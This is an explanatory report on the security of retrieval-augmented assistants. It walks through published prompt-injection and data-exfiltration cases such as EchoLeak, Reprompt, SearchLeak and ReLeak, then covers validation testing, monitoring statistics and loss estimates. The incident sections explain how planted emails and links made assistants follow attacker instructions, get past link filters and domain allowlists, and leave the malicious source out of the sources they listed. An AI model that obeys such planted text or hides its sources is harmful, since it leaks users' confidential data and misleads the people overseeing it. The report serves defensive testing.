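Microsoft 365 Copilot is a RAG assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending an employee one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that when the employee later asked Copilot a question, the retriever could select the email along with internal documents. The model then followed the email's instructions, and its answer caused the employee's browser to send confidential details to the attacker's server.

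"Zero-click" means the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but they did have to use Copilot. The attacker didn't need to guess what the employee would ask, because Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. Anything in the model's context could leak, including the chat history and the retrieved documents.

Copilot's access rules worked throughout. It retrieved only what the employee had a right to read, so a leakage test with pairs of accounts would have found nothing wrong. Four other controls failed:

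| Control | What it assumed | Why it failed | Test that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Instructions to a model look different from ordinary business requests | The email read like a request to the employee | Adaptive attacks in the style of ordinary business email |
| Link redaction | The filter recognises every link that the chat window can display | It missed some valid ways of writing a link | Every link format that the chat window supports |
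| Content security policy, which limits the browser to approved domains | Approved domains don't pass data on to others | An approved Microsoft service fetched outside addresses | A check of whether each approved domain forwards requests |
| Source mentions | The model names the documents it used | The model left out the malicious email when told to | A comparison of the sources shown with the retrieval log |

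The four assumptions were different, so this was not a simple common-cause failure. But once the classifier had failed, the model was following the attacker's instructions, so the attacker could choose the output that the last three controls had to handle.

The researchers also had time to work on one control after another. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that they spent about three months studying Copilot. One version of the attack required the employee to click a link and another required them to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site, but the final version required neither.

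Testers could have found the weaknesses in link redaction and the content security policy without getting past the classifier. As in the test of the separated payment component, they could have replaced the model with a program. This program would write a canary marker into every kind of link and image, and the testers would watch a test server for requests containing the marker.

Aim found the flaw in January and reported it to Microsoft. Goldman reports that Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found more problems in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the full fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

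There is no public evidence that anyone used EchoLeak in a real attack. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and Ravia wrote that Aim knew of no affected customers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded "Exploitation: none" on 14 June 2025 in an assessment included in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). None of these sources explains how anyone searched for past attacks. Employees would have had little to report, because Copilot could leave the attacker's email out of the sources it listed.

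Reddy and Gujral recommend many countermeasures, including a stricter content security policy and keeping outside emails out of answers about internal matters. They worked from public information and ran no experiments, so an operator should enter these measures as "assumed". Their account of outside emails is also inconsistent. They write that excluding these emails would defeat EchoLeak by design, but their table of countermeasures lists using only internal sources by default as failing to stop the automatic leak.

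### Safeguards that covered only part of an exchange

*Reprompt*, by the data security company Varonis, describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot, that began when a user clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft site. A safeguard removed sensitive data from Copilot's first outgoing web request but not from later ones, so Copilot sent the data when it repeated the request. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the safeguard to save time.

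Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that researchers used an attack on Copilot to obtain a test user's name, location and details from the chat history. The attack continued after the user closed the chat. Later instructions came from the attacker's server, so inspecting the original link would not have shown what Copilot had revealed.

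According to the security site BeyondMachines, Varonis reported the Copilot flaw on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. A tester who made one request per session would have measured an attack success rate of zero. A tester could expose the flaw only by making Copilot repeat each blocked action and checking every outgoing request for a canary marker.

Varonis stated that Reprompt did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described a similar attack on that product's search function. The attack also began with one click on a Microsoft link, and the researchers were surprised that Reprompt's opening technique still worked.

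In SearchLeak, two controls on Copilot's output failed. Copilot converted potentially active content in its answers to harmless text only after it had finished writing, but the browser processed the answer as it appeared on the screen. The content security policy should have stopped data from reaching an outside server, but it allowed requests to Bing. Bing fetched the attacker's address from its own servers, where the browser's policy doesn't apply.

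An attacker could have obtained emails, meeting details and any indexed files that the user could read. Some emails might contain sign-in codes for other services. A tester who examined only the finished answer would have seen the harmless version, so the test has to record network traffic from the moment Copilot starts writing. Varonis notes that the attack needed every step to succeed, so one working control would have stopped it.

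Microsoft catalogued the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June, according to The Next Web. Varonis published its account on 15 June, after Microsoft had fixed it. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) reports no public evidence of active exploitation by then.

### The same assumption fails again

The list of approved domains that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. EchoLeak had shown that an approved service could pass data on, and a year later SearchLeak did the same through a different service. Microsoft had apparently closed the route that Aim reported without finding every other approved service that could pass data on.

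In December 2026 the EchoLeak team, which now belongs to Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft's injection protections failed again. The researchers had used AI agents to write and test malicious requests, much like the automated searches that broke most published defences. They found three separate ways for data to leave:

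| Route | False assumption | Test that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| An image request through Bing | Approved domains don't pass data on | A check of whether each approved domain forwards requests |
| Links in files that Copilot created | Data can leave only while the user is chatting | Watching the test server after the chat has ended |
| Code that Copilot ran in an isolated environment | The environment has no outside network access | Running a harmless program that tries to contact a test server |

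Microsoft's background software opened the links in the files, and could do so after the conversation had ended. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that Microsoft's documentation described the code environment as blocking outgoing traffic. A customer could have tested this claim about the control's design in minutes.

SearchLeak and ReLeak both used Bing to fetch an outside address. It is unclear whether the June fix failed or covered only a different Bing function. A regression test, which repeats old attacks after a fix, can help answer this question. Cato knew of no affected customers.

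Another attack on Copilot, CoSnitch, changed what the assistant remembered between conversations. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported in August 2026 that Varonis had found it and Microsoft had fixed it. A test that resets the assistant's memory after every attempt would miss this kind of lasting effect.

### Restrictions that missed an entrance or an exit

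A control can protect one of an assistant's inputs and leave another open. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* relays one such case from Rein Security, a security vendor. The assistant answered questions about products and could retrieve content from outside websites. A classifier appeared to restrict conversations to shopping, but the ordinary search field had weaker filtering than the chat window. The designers had, in effect, assumed that malicious requests would arrive through the chat.

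Rein Security says its researchers obtained the assistant's internal instructions and ran code in its backend, but accessed no data beyond their own test session and modified no production systems. They found the flaws on 12 March 2026 and reported them the next day. Rein Security said the retailer had still not fixed them on 16 July. Sending the same harmless off-topic request through every input field would have exposed the difference in filtering between them.

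This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the Copilot flaws. Rein Security has not named the retailer, for legal reasons, so outsiders can't check the account, and the retailer has not confirmed it publicly. Rein Security also argues that filtering a model's inputs and outputs is not enough and that operators need to monitor what the assistant does. As a security vendor, it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

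Several other assistants restricted outgoing data but left a route open. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, another vendor's account, reports that Atlassian's assistant Rovo leaked project tickets and internal documents despite a company-wide restriction on web search. In August 2026, Mascellino's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reported that one crafted link could make Rovo send out company data, a flaw that Atlassian fixed.

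OpenAI built ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode to reduce data theft by prompt injection. It limits connections to outside services and disables some features. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, researchers at Check Point bypassed it through pop-up windows in ChatGPT's preview of web pages. The preview ran in an isolated part of the browser, but the pop-ups weren't confined there. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

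Meta's assistant Muse had a monitor on outgoing traffic and a system that kept passwords and other credentials away from the model. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reports that the security firm NebuSec got past both, starting from one malicious web page. The damage stayed within the individual user's virtual machine, which suggests that the machine's isolation worked, although the researchers did not demonstrate an attack on it. Meta fixed the flaws, and there was no evidence that attackers had exploited them.

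Limits on what the assistant can send out work only if they cover every route. In these products, the uncovered route was often in ordinary software, such as a page preview or a document converter, so an operator who tests only the model will not find it.

### Confidential emails without an attacker

Microsoft lets organisations mark emails with sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", and set policies that should keep Copilot from processing them. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails anyway. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* notes that the labels were in place and the policies configured correctly. The UK's National Health Service flagged the problem internally.

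Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* reports that Microsoft attributed the failure to a code error and began deploying a fix in early February. The error affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that the Inbox appears to have been protected. Customers had assumed that a policy on labelled emails would apply wherever an email was stored.

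According to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026), Microsoft says nobody saw information they were not authorised to see. If so, the error didn't expose one employee's emails to another, but the policies still failed to keep the text away from Copilot as intended. Attacks such as EchoLeak can steal whatever enters the model's context, so an operator who relied on labels to limit that damage would have had less protection than it believed. Microsoft had not said how many organisations the error affected.

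A canary test would have exposed the error if the tester had put a labelled email in each folder, with unlabelled copies as the positive control. A tester who tested only the Inbox would probably have missed the error.

The test should also cover each application. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, a summary by the news aggregator Briefly, content excluded from Copilot in some Office applications remains available to it elsewhere, such as in Teams. With three folders and four applications, the firm would need to test 12 combinations, which it could do automatically every night. An attack test would not have found this failure, or the deleted document that Copilot kept using in *ConfusedPilot*.

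### How long the flaws stayed open

| Case | Reported to the operator or vendor | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | 31 August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Label failure | 21 January 2026 | From early February 2026 |
| Retail assistant (vendor's account) | 13 March 2026 | Not by 16 July 2026 |
| ReLeak | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 |

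Microsoft took roughly four months to fix EchoLeak and more than four to fix Reprompt. The last fix for ReLeak came between 87 and 109 days after Cato reported the flaw. These periods understate the exposure, because each flaw existed before anyone reported it.

A customer can do little to shorten this time when the vendor runs the service. Ravia wrote that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak. The customer can still limit what an unknown flaw could expose by choosing which documents the assistant may index.

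### What incident reports can and cannot prove

One working attack disproves a claim that something can't happen, however many tests the system has passed. ReLeak, for example, refuted the claim that Copilot's code environment blocked outgoing traffic. But one successful attack can't disprove a claim that a classifier lowers the attack success rate (ASR) to 10%, because a single email could get through whether the rate was 1% or 90%. Estimating the rate requires the number of attempts, which Ravia's account of EchoLeak doesn't give.

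Published cases also can't show how common flaws are, because they depend on who looked and who published:

expected number of published flaws = existing flaws × P(found) × P(published, if found)

Most of the cases in this section involve Copilot, but two research teams account for nearly all of the attacks on it, so the count may reflect their interest in Copilot as much as its security. Suppose one assistant has 20 flaws and researchers find and publish 25% of them, while a less popular assistant has 100 flaws and they find and publish 1%. The public record would then contain five flaws for the first assistant and one for the second, although the second has five times as many in total.

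Published reports also leave out most of the attacks that controls stopped. Microsoft's classifier may have blocked thousands of malicious emails without researchers reporting each one. EchoLeak and ReLeak show that a skilled attacker could get past the classifier, but they don't show that removing it would leave the risk unchanged.

Severity scores describe how easy and how damaging an attack would be, not how often anyone attempts it, so they don't supply the missing rate either. They also vary between assessors. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 and SearchLeak 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave both 7.5. GCVE lists the EchoLeak scores, and The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) lists those for SearchLeak.

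The absence of known attacks is evidence of safety only to the extent that somebody would have noticed one. If p is the probability of a real attack before looking, and d is the chance that investigators would have detected it, then after they find nothing the probability is

p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

Suppose the building firm thinks there was a 10% chance that someone had used a flaw against it. Finding no attack lowers that probability to about 0.6% if the firm's monitoring would have detected 95% of attacks, but only to 8.2% if it would have detected 20%. Ars Technica reports that Reprompt escaped the security software on users' devices, so finding no attack with such software is closer to the second case. A vendor that keeps complete server logs and searches them may be closer to the first, but customers can't tell which applies unless the vendor explains how it searched.

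## How is a system in service validated, and kept valid?

Many of the Copilot failures arose outside the model, so an operator has to validate the whole system. Validation means collecting evidence that the controls reduce risk in the deployed system, with its real documents, permissions and connected software. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, warns that a model with strong benchmark scores may still fail once an operator adds retrieval, guardrails and its own data.

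NIST's SP 800-53A, a guide to assessing security controls, describes three ways to collect evidence. Assessors examine documents, settings and logs, interview the people who run the system, and test a control by operating it under set conditions and comparing the result with what should have happened.

Suppose the building firm's policy says that the injection classifier scans every supplier document. An assessor examines the settings and finds the classifier switched on. In an interview, an administrator mentions that estimators sometimes upload urgent quotes straight to the index. The assessor then sends a harmless document by that route to test whether the classifier scans it. The settings alone would not have revealed this route, and the assessor would not have known to test it without the interview.

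### What NIST and OWASP currently offer

NIST's general catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, covers information systems of every kind. NIST is therefore writing control overlays, which select and adapt controls for particular uses of AI. NIST aimed to issue a first public draft early in the US fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. However, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no public draft when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. (The project had just replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in its name, following an executive order.)

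The page proposes five use cases, and the one closest to RAG is a generative assistant. The only overlay outline it lists, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), is a January discussion draft on predictive AI, so an operator can't yet validate a RAG system against a finished overlay.

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard* is further along. Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including chapters on change control, vector databases and monitoring. OWASP assigns each requirement to one of three levels and recommends that most production systems meet at least the second. For example, agents' credentials must change on a defined schedule. An assessor can check this easily, but a pass doesn't measure how much the control lowers the attack success rate (ASR). The standard also leaves risk assessment to other frameworks.

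OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* provides a testing method. Version 1.0 appeared in November 2025 and covers the application, model, data and infrastructure, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. OWASP still lists it as an incubator project, its category for early-stage projects. Operators can draw test cases from both documents, but they have to plan their system's validation themselves.

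### Recording the exact configuration

A test result applies only to the configuration tested, so the firm first records everything that could change the result. The record includes the versions of the model, document parser and embedding model, the standing instructions, the index settings, the filter thresholds, the permissions and the available tools. It also includes a dated list of the documents in the corpus, with a hash of each. If a later test fails, the firm can check whether the system has changed since the previous test.

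The record may not match what the software does. In their tests of TriShieldRAG, Mohanty and colleagues checked that the vectors in each index belonged to the right passages by recomputing the vectors of seven passages, including the first and last. The cosine similarity with the stored vectors was 1.0000. When they added the title to a longer passage before computing its vector, the similarity fell to between 0.43 and 0.68. If a firm embedded its old documents without titles and its new ones with titles, the search would still return plausible passages without an error message, but planted documents could rank differently than they did in the test.

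Checking seven passages can reveal a fault that shifts every vector after some point, because the last passage would no longer match. The check would probably miss a change to only a few vectors. A written configuration can also list a control that does nothing, such as TriShieldRAG's distance check, which gave every document a score of zero.

### Checking every route into the system

The firm next lists every way that text can reach the model and sends a harmless marked document through each one. Suppose the logs show the following:

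| Route | Supplier rule | Injection classifier | Access rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice sent by email | Ran | Ran | Ran |
| Quote uploaded by an estimator | Did not run | Did not run | Ran |
| Page copied from a supplier's website | Ran | Ran | Did not run |
| File attached to a chat | Did not run | Ran | Ran |

The firm could measure an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% in tests with emailed invoices and still have almost no protection against a malicious quote that an estimator uploads. The check shows where each control runs, but not whether it would stop an attack there.

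The list may also be incomplete. To look for missing routes, the firm can draw passages at random from the index and trace each one back to a recorded entry. If it can trace all 300 passages in a sample, it can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the index came in by an unknown route. This check could still miss a rarely used route, or text that reaches the model without entering the index, such as a chat attachment.

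### Testing in a faithful copy

Attack tests belong in an isolated copy of the system, because a false bank account number planted in the real index could mislead a clerk. The copy needs the same corpus, permissions and settings, with dummy versions of tools such as the payment software. In the copy, the firm can compare the results of attacks with each control off and on, and let an adaptive attacker make thousands of attempts.

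To check that the copy matches the real system, the firm can send the same 200 ordinary questions to both and compare which passages each retrieves and which controls run. Software can do this because it requires no judgement about the answers. If the retrieved passages differ for 50 of the questions, the results of attacks on the copy may not apply to the real system.

Such differences often come from a smaller corpus. A copy that leaves out most of the firm's documents could make an attack look much more successful than it would be in service, because fewer correct passages compete with the planted ones.

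Even an accurate copy can miss faults that appear only in real use. Suppose the firm has set its classifier to let documents through if it takes more than two seconds to respond. The classifier may never reach that limit in the copy but exceed it every Monday morning in production. Dummy tools also hide faults in the real ones. Customers of a hosted assistant usually can't copy it, though they may be able to set up a separate test organisation on the same service.

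### Limited tests in production

Tests on the live system can find these remaining differences, but they need tight limits. The manager responsible for the assistant specifies in writing which accounts and documents the testers may use and which actions they may take, and names someone who can stop the test. If a vendor hosts the service, the firm also needs the vendor's permission.

The testers use canary documents and test accounts. For example, they could invent a supplier called Testholm Joinery, which no clerk has a reason to ask about, and add a harmless contract for it that only one test account may read. They can then repeat the leakage and deletion tests from the copy, to check that only the permitted account retrieves the contract and that no account does after they delete it. They also trigger an alert with a forbidden request and record how long someone takes to respond.

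The staff who handle alerts should not know the date of the test, or their response time will look better than usual. The test accounts should have no special exemptions. Afterwards, the testers remove every canary and confirm that no passages, vectors or stored answers from them remain.

These tests show that controls run on the live system and that people respond to alerts. They provide little evidence about skilled attacks, because a canary is harmless and the firm can safely run only a few tests. The firm still has to measure the ASR on the copy.

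### Keeping a trace of each answer

For every question, the assistant should log the configuration, the user's permissions, the version and rank of each retrieved passage, each control's decision, the answer, the sources it displayed and any tool use. Mohanty and colleagues could tell only from such traces that a single rule in the first layer was responsible for TriShieldRAG's success against the standard attack.

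AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a similar use of intermediate results at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. The hospital's application summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up care. The testers compared the final output with an expert's and also checked the facts the model had extracted. They then applied the medical guideline's decision tree to those facts and compared the result with the recommendation. This can show whether a wrong recommendation came from a misread report or a misapplied guideline.

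A trace doesn't show whether a source is true, and it may not record what the user's browser does with the answer. It also contains confidential questions and passages, so it needs its own access rules. When the firm decides how long to keep traces, it has to balance privacy against the time it takes to find an attack. If it deletes traces after 30 days and discovers a false notice after six months, it can't identify most of the people who received the wrong answer.

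### What outside testers have found

Outside testers are less likely to share the designers' assumptions. In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. Thirteen of the 17 applications used RAG, and all but one were already in production or limited use.

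Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, although two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Even 300 independent attack attempts without a success would show only that the ASR is below about 1%. Testers struggled to find or create suitable test data for 13 applications, and lacked detailed traces for four. Security was also a minor concern for most participants. In the pilot's tally of risks, inaccuracy applied to 15 applications, but security and inappropriate disclosure of data applied to only three each.

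IMDA and the foundation did not seek access to the test results. The pilot is therefore good evidence of how companies test deployed applications, but it can't show how often attacks on them succeed. The separate case studies describe some of the methods:

| Application | Method | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's internal knowledge assistant | Attempts to extract confidential information | The published example shows one blocked attempt, which gives no success rate |
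| Road safety chatbot | Attacks developed on substitute models, then tried on the chatbot | Attacks often fail to transfer between models |
| Customer service chatbot | Software scored the attacks, and experts reviewed only high-risk responses with low scores | Experts could correct false alarms but not find successes the software had missed |

These details come from AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm*, *Verify AI* and *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (all 2025).

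The pilot's successor, the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), began in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Singapore also announced an accreditation programme for testing firms that month. Accreditation can show that a tester is competent, but an operator still has to check what the tests covered.

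One Sandbox test involved a chatbot that explains staff benefits at Kasikornbank, a Thai bank. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that the bank's technology company expected a routine exercise. The testers tested it in Thai, romanised Thai, English and a mixture of Thai and English. In response to one attack in Thai, the chatbot named specific securities in a way that a reader could take for investment advice.

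IMDA's red-teaming challenge in January 2026 found a similar weakness. Experts from 14 Asia-Pacific countries attacked several applications, which proved far more secure in English than in Southeast Asian languages. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) calls the prevention of data leakage "a work in progress" and says detailed findings will follow later in the year. Given the gap between languages, the building firm should test its classifier in Polish too if it receives invoices in Polish. Operators also can't simply copy guardrails from one context to another, a lesson the AI Verify Foundation draws from another customer service chatbot.

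The Singapore government has also worked with Google to test AI agents. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* describes indirect prompt injection as the most prominent cybersecurity risk in that trial. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* reports that an agent handling applications for social assistance occasionally visited other, potentially malicious websites because it mistook text on a page for instructions. These agents browsed websites rather than searching a company's documents, so the result applies only indirectly to RAG.

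No operator appears to publish repeated red-team results for a deployed RAG system. The recurring public competition on prompt injection publishes results, but it tests models in simulated tasks. So outsiders can't see whether the residual risk of a particular assistant is rising or falling.

### Changes that void earlier results

Testing often leads to changes that require more testing. Unique's *AI Verify Foundation*, an account by one of the companies in the pilot, reports that the test results helped the company adjust its search and prompts. Those results may no longer describe the adjusted system.

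The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* recommends an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. According to SoftwareSeni's *OWASP AI Testing Guide*, OWASP guidance from April 2026 rejects red teaming as a one-off check before release, because an agent's tools may change before the testers finish. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which publishes this series of guides, has many security vendors among its sponsors, and they would benefit from more frequent testing. The argument is still sound, but it doesn't require the firm to repeat every test after every change.

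| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How often the model believes or obeys planted text | Adaptive attacks and ordinary questions |
| Standing instructions | How the model treats retrieved text, and how often it refuses | Adaptive attacks and ordinary questions |
| Embedding model | Which passages the retriever selects, and the filter thresholds | Retrieval tests, threshold checks and poisoning attacks |
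| Index settings | Which genuine passages compete with a planted one | Recall measurements and poisoning attacks |
| Corpus | How many genuine sources support an answer, and how unusual a false one looks | Poisoning attacks on new topics, and false alarm rates |
| Permissions | Which documents each account can retrieve | Tests with pairs of accounts |
| New tool | What an injected instruction can cause | Injection attacks and limits on actions |

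The TriShieldRAG tests show how much a control's error rate can depend on the corpus. Mohanty and colleagues measured how often the second layer gave its highest trust score to a false document when four of the five retrieved documents were false. With the same scoring rule and weights, this happened for 63% of questions on HotpotQA, 32% on Natural Questions and 12% on MS-MARCO. A firm that measured a rate of 12% on one document collection could not assume the same rate on another.

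The system can change without any decision by the firm, for example when a vendor updates a hosted model or the corpus grows by hundreds of documents a week. To detect this drift, the firm can send a fixed set of questions every night and compare the retrieved passages, blocked documents and answers with the previous results. It should set a threshold in advance, such as a change in 5% of the answers, that triggers a wider retest. The firm also needs new adaptive tests at regular intervals, because the fixed questions can't show whether attackers have found a new method.

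### How a faster search can weaken a defence

Changing an index setting can affect which passages a system finds, as well as its speed. In the TriShieldRAG tests, comparing every question with all 2.68 million vectors would have been too slow, so Mohanty and colleagues divided the vectors into 6,550 groups and searched only the groups closest to the question. Searching fewer groups is faster but lowers recall, the share of the five truly closest passages that the search finds.

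If the search misses genuine passages but still finds the planted ones, the planted ones make up more of the relevant evidence. The paper calculates their effective share as

ρ = n / (n + r × (k − n))

Here n is the number of planted documents retrieved, k is the number of documents the search should return and r is the recall. With one planted document among five and a recall of 0.72, the share is 1 / (1 + 0.72 × 4), or about 0.258.

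| Groups searched | Recall | Effective share of one planted document |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.203 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.207 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.216 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.258 |

(The paper prints 0.263 in the last row, which doesn't match its formula, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.) On Natural Questions, TriShieldRAG's consistency score begins to favour false documents when their share reaches 0.214. At a recall of 0.98, one planted document among five keeps the share below that threshold. If an engineer speeds up the search by reducing the number of groups from 16 to one, the same document pushes the share above it, even though the documents, the model and the defence are unchanged.

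This is a calculation, and Mohanty and colleagues did not run an attack to measure the ASR at the lower recall. Their formula also assumes that nothing replaces the missed passages, but a search would normally return the next-best ones, which might still support the correct answer. The reversal point is uncertain too. It was 0.209 on one half of the questions and 0.219 on the other, so the result for four groups is too close to call.

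The paper goes too far when it claims that a faster setting could push a system past the reversal point with nothing planted, because the formula gives a share of zero when n is zero. The calculation is still a good reason to retest after such a change, since a test of speed alone would show only an improvement. The firm can compare the fast search with an exact one on a few hundred questions, then repeat the poisoning test with a single planted document.

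### Monitoring when attacks are rare

Between tests, the firm relies on monitoring. Suppose its corpus contains a million documents, of which ten are malicious. A monitor detects 95% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 989,990 |

On average, only 9.5 of about 10,010 alerts are real, or roughly one in a thousand. The general formula is

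P(malicious | alert) = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate and b is the base rate, the share of documents that are malicious. At two minutes per alert, one person would need more than eight working weeks to review them all, and would probably stop reading them carefully long before the end.

Improving the monitor to catch all ten malicious documents would hardly help, because only one alert in a thousand would be real. Lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, so roughly one alert in 12 would be real. To show that the rate is that low, the firm would need to test about 30,000 harmless documents without a false alarm.

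The firm can also limit monitoring to the documents that could do the most damage. Suppose 2,000 documents contain bank details, and eight of the ten malicious documents are among them. A monitor that checks only these 2,000 produces about 7.6 real alerts and 20 false ones, so more than a quarter of its alerts are real. However, it does not check the other two malicious documents.

The most useful alerts concern events that should never happen in normal use:

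- An account without permission retrieves a canary document.
- The assistant tries to pay an account that is not in the supplier register.
- A passage in the index has no record of how it entered.
- The assistant contacts an unapproved outside address.

Almost any such event deserves investigation, even if the cause turns out to be a software fault. Weaker indicators include a sudden increase in uploads from one supplier and a new document that appears in answers to unrelated questions, since both often have innocent causes. The AI Verify Foundation suggests observing where people ignore or overrule an application's output, which could also help to find false answers. The tests of TriShieldRAG showed that agreement among models is a poor indicator of safety.

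### Why an absence of alerts proves little

A period without alerts may mean that nobody attacked or that the monitor missed the attacks. Canary documents, which are harmless documents that resemble known attacks, can help distinguish these explanations by measuring the monitor's detection rate. Suppose the firm plants 20 canaries over three months and the monitor flags 12. The estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%.

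If the monitor's true detection rate is 60% and detections are independent, it has about a 6% chance of missing three malicious documents in a row. Three months without a real alert are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as three malicious documents in the corpus. If the detection rate is only 10%, the number rises to 28.

Documents from one attacker are unlikely to be independent, however. If they all share a feature that the monitor can't detect, it will miss every one. The 60% also applies only to attacks that resemble the canaries. A monitor that looks for hidden instructions may be unable to detect an altered discount in Norland Timber's contract, so a lack of alerts would provide no evidence about that threat.

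## How is residual risk put into numbers, and who may accept it?

Tests and monitoring give the building firm attack success rates and alert counts. A manager deciding whether to keep the assistant running also needs to know what the remaining attacks could cost. Analysts multiply the chance that an attack succeeds by the loss it would cause to get the expected loss, which is the average loss over many such attacks.

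### From attack counts to dollars

Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, applied this method to a small RAG service. Its corpus contained 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers, and its model was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. They attacked the service with the scanner garak, using five families of probes, and compared three controls with an unprotected baseline:

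- Access control kept the personal data out of retrieval.
- Redaction used Microsoft's Presidio software to find and replace names and numbers in retrieved passages before the model read them.
- Guardrails used NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails to check each finished answer against a policy file.

The table shows how many attempts succeeded. Moulton and colleagues ran each family once per configuration.

| Probe family | What it attempts | Attempts | No control | Access control | Redaction | Guardrails |
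|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Make the service reveal personal records | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Latent injection | Place instructions in the retrieved context | 160 | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 |
| Prompt injection | Give the model instructions directly | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Divergence | Make the model repeat the attacker's text | 180 | 138 | 146 | 138 | 143 |
| Attack generation | Provoke failures with prompts written by another model | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

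Each count was converted into a probability with Laplace's estimate. Fifty successes in 50 attempts gives 51/52, or 98.1%, and zero successes in 50 attempts gives 1/52, or 1.9%.

Moulton and colleagues used triangular distributions for the losses. An analyst chooses a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, and the probability density rises in a straight line from the minimum to the most likely value, then falls in a straight line to the maximum. For a leak of personal data, the three values were $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000. They say they took the values from IBM's 2024 report on data breaches, but they don't show how they derived a separate range for each probe family.

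They then ran 10,000 simulations for each family and configuration. Each simulation drew at random whether the attack succeeded and, if it did, drew a loss from the triangular distribution. The average of the 10,000 results is the expected loss. To compare the controls, they calculated

return on control = (expected loss without the control − expected loss with it) / cost of the control

and assigned every control a cost of $30,000.

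| Expected loss | No control | Access control | Redaction | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | $181,223 | $3,157 | $3,685 | $180,077 |
| Latent injection | $73,310 | $8,856 | $73,043 | $73,048 |
| Prompt injection | $53,718 | $94 | $53,682 | $53,613 |
| Divergence | $2,863 | $3,021 | $2,807 | $2,894 |
| Attack generation | $2,598 | $3,838 | $1,208 | $2,624 |
| **Total** | **$313,712** | **$18,966** | **$134,425** | **$312,256** |
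| **Return per dollar** | | **9.83** | **5.97** | **0.05** |

(Dividing the printed totals gives 9.82 and 5.98, a difference too small to matter.)

### Checking the table by hand

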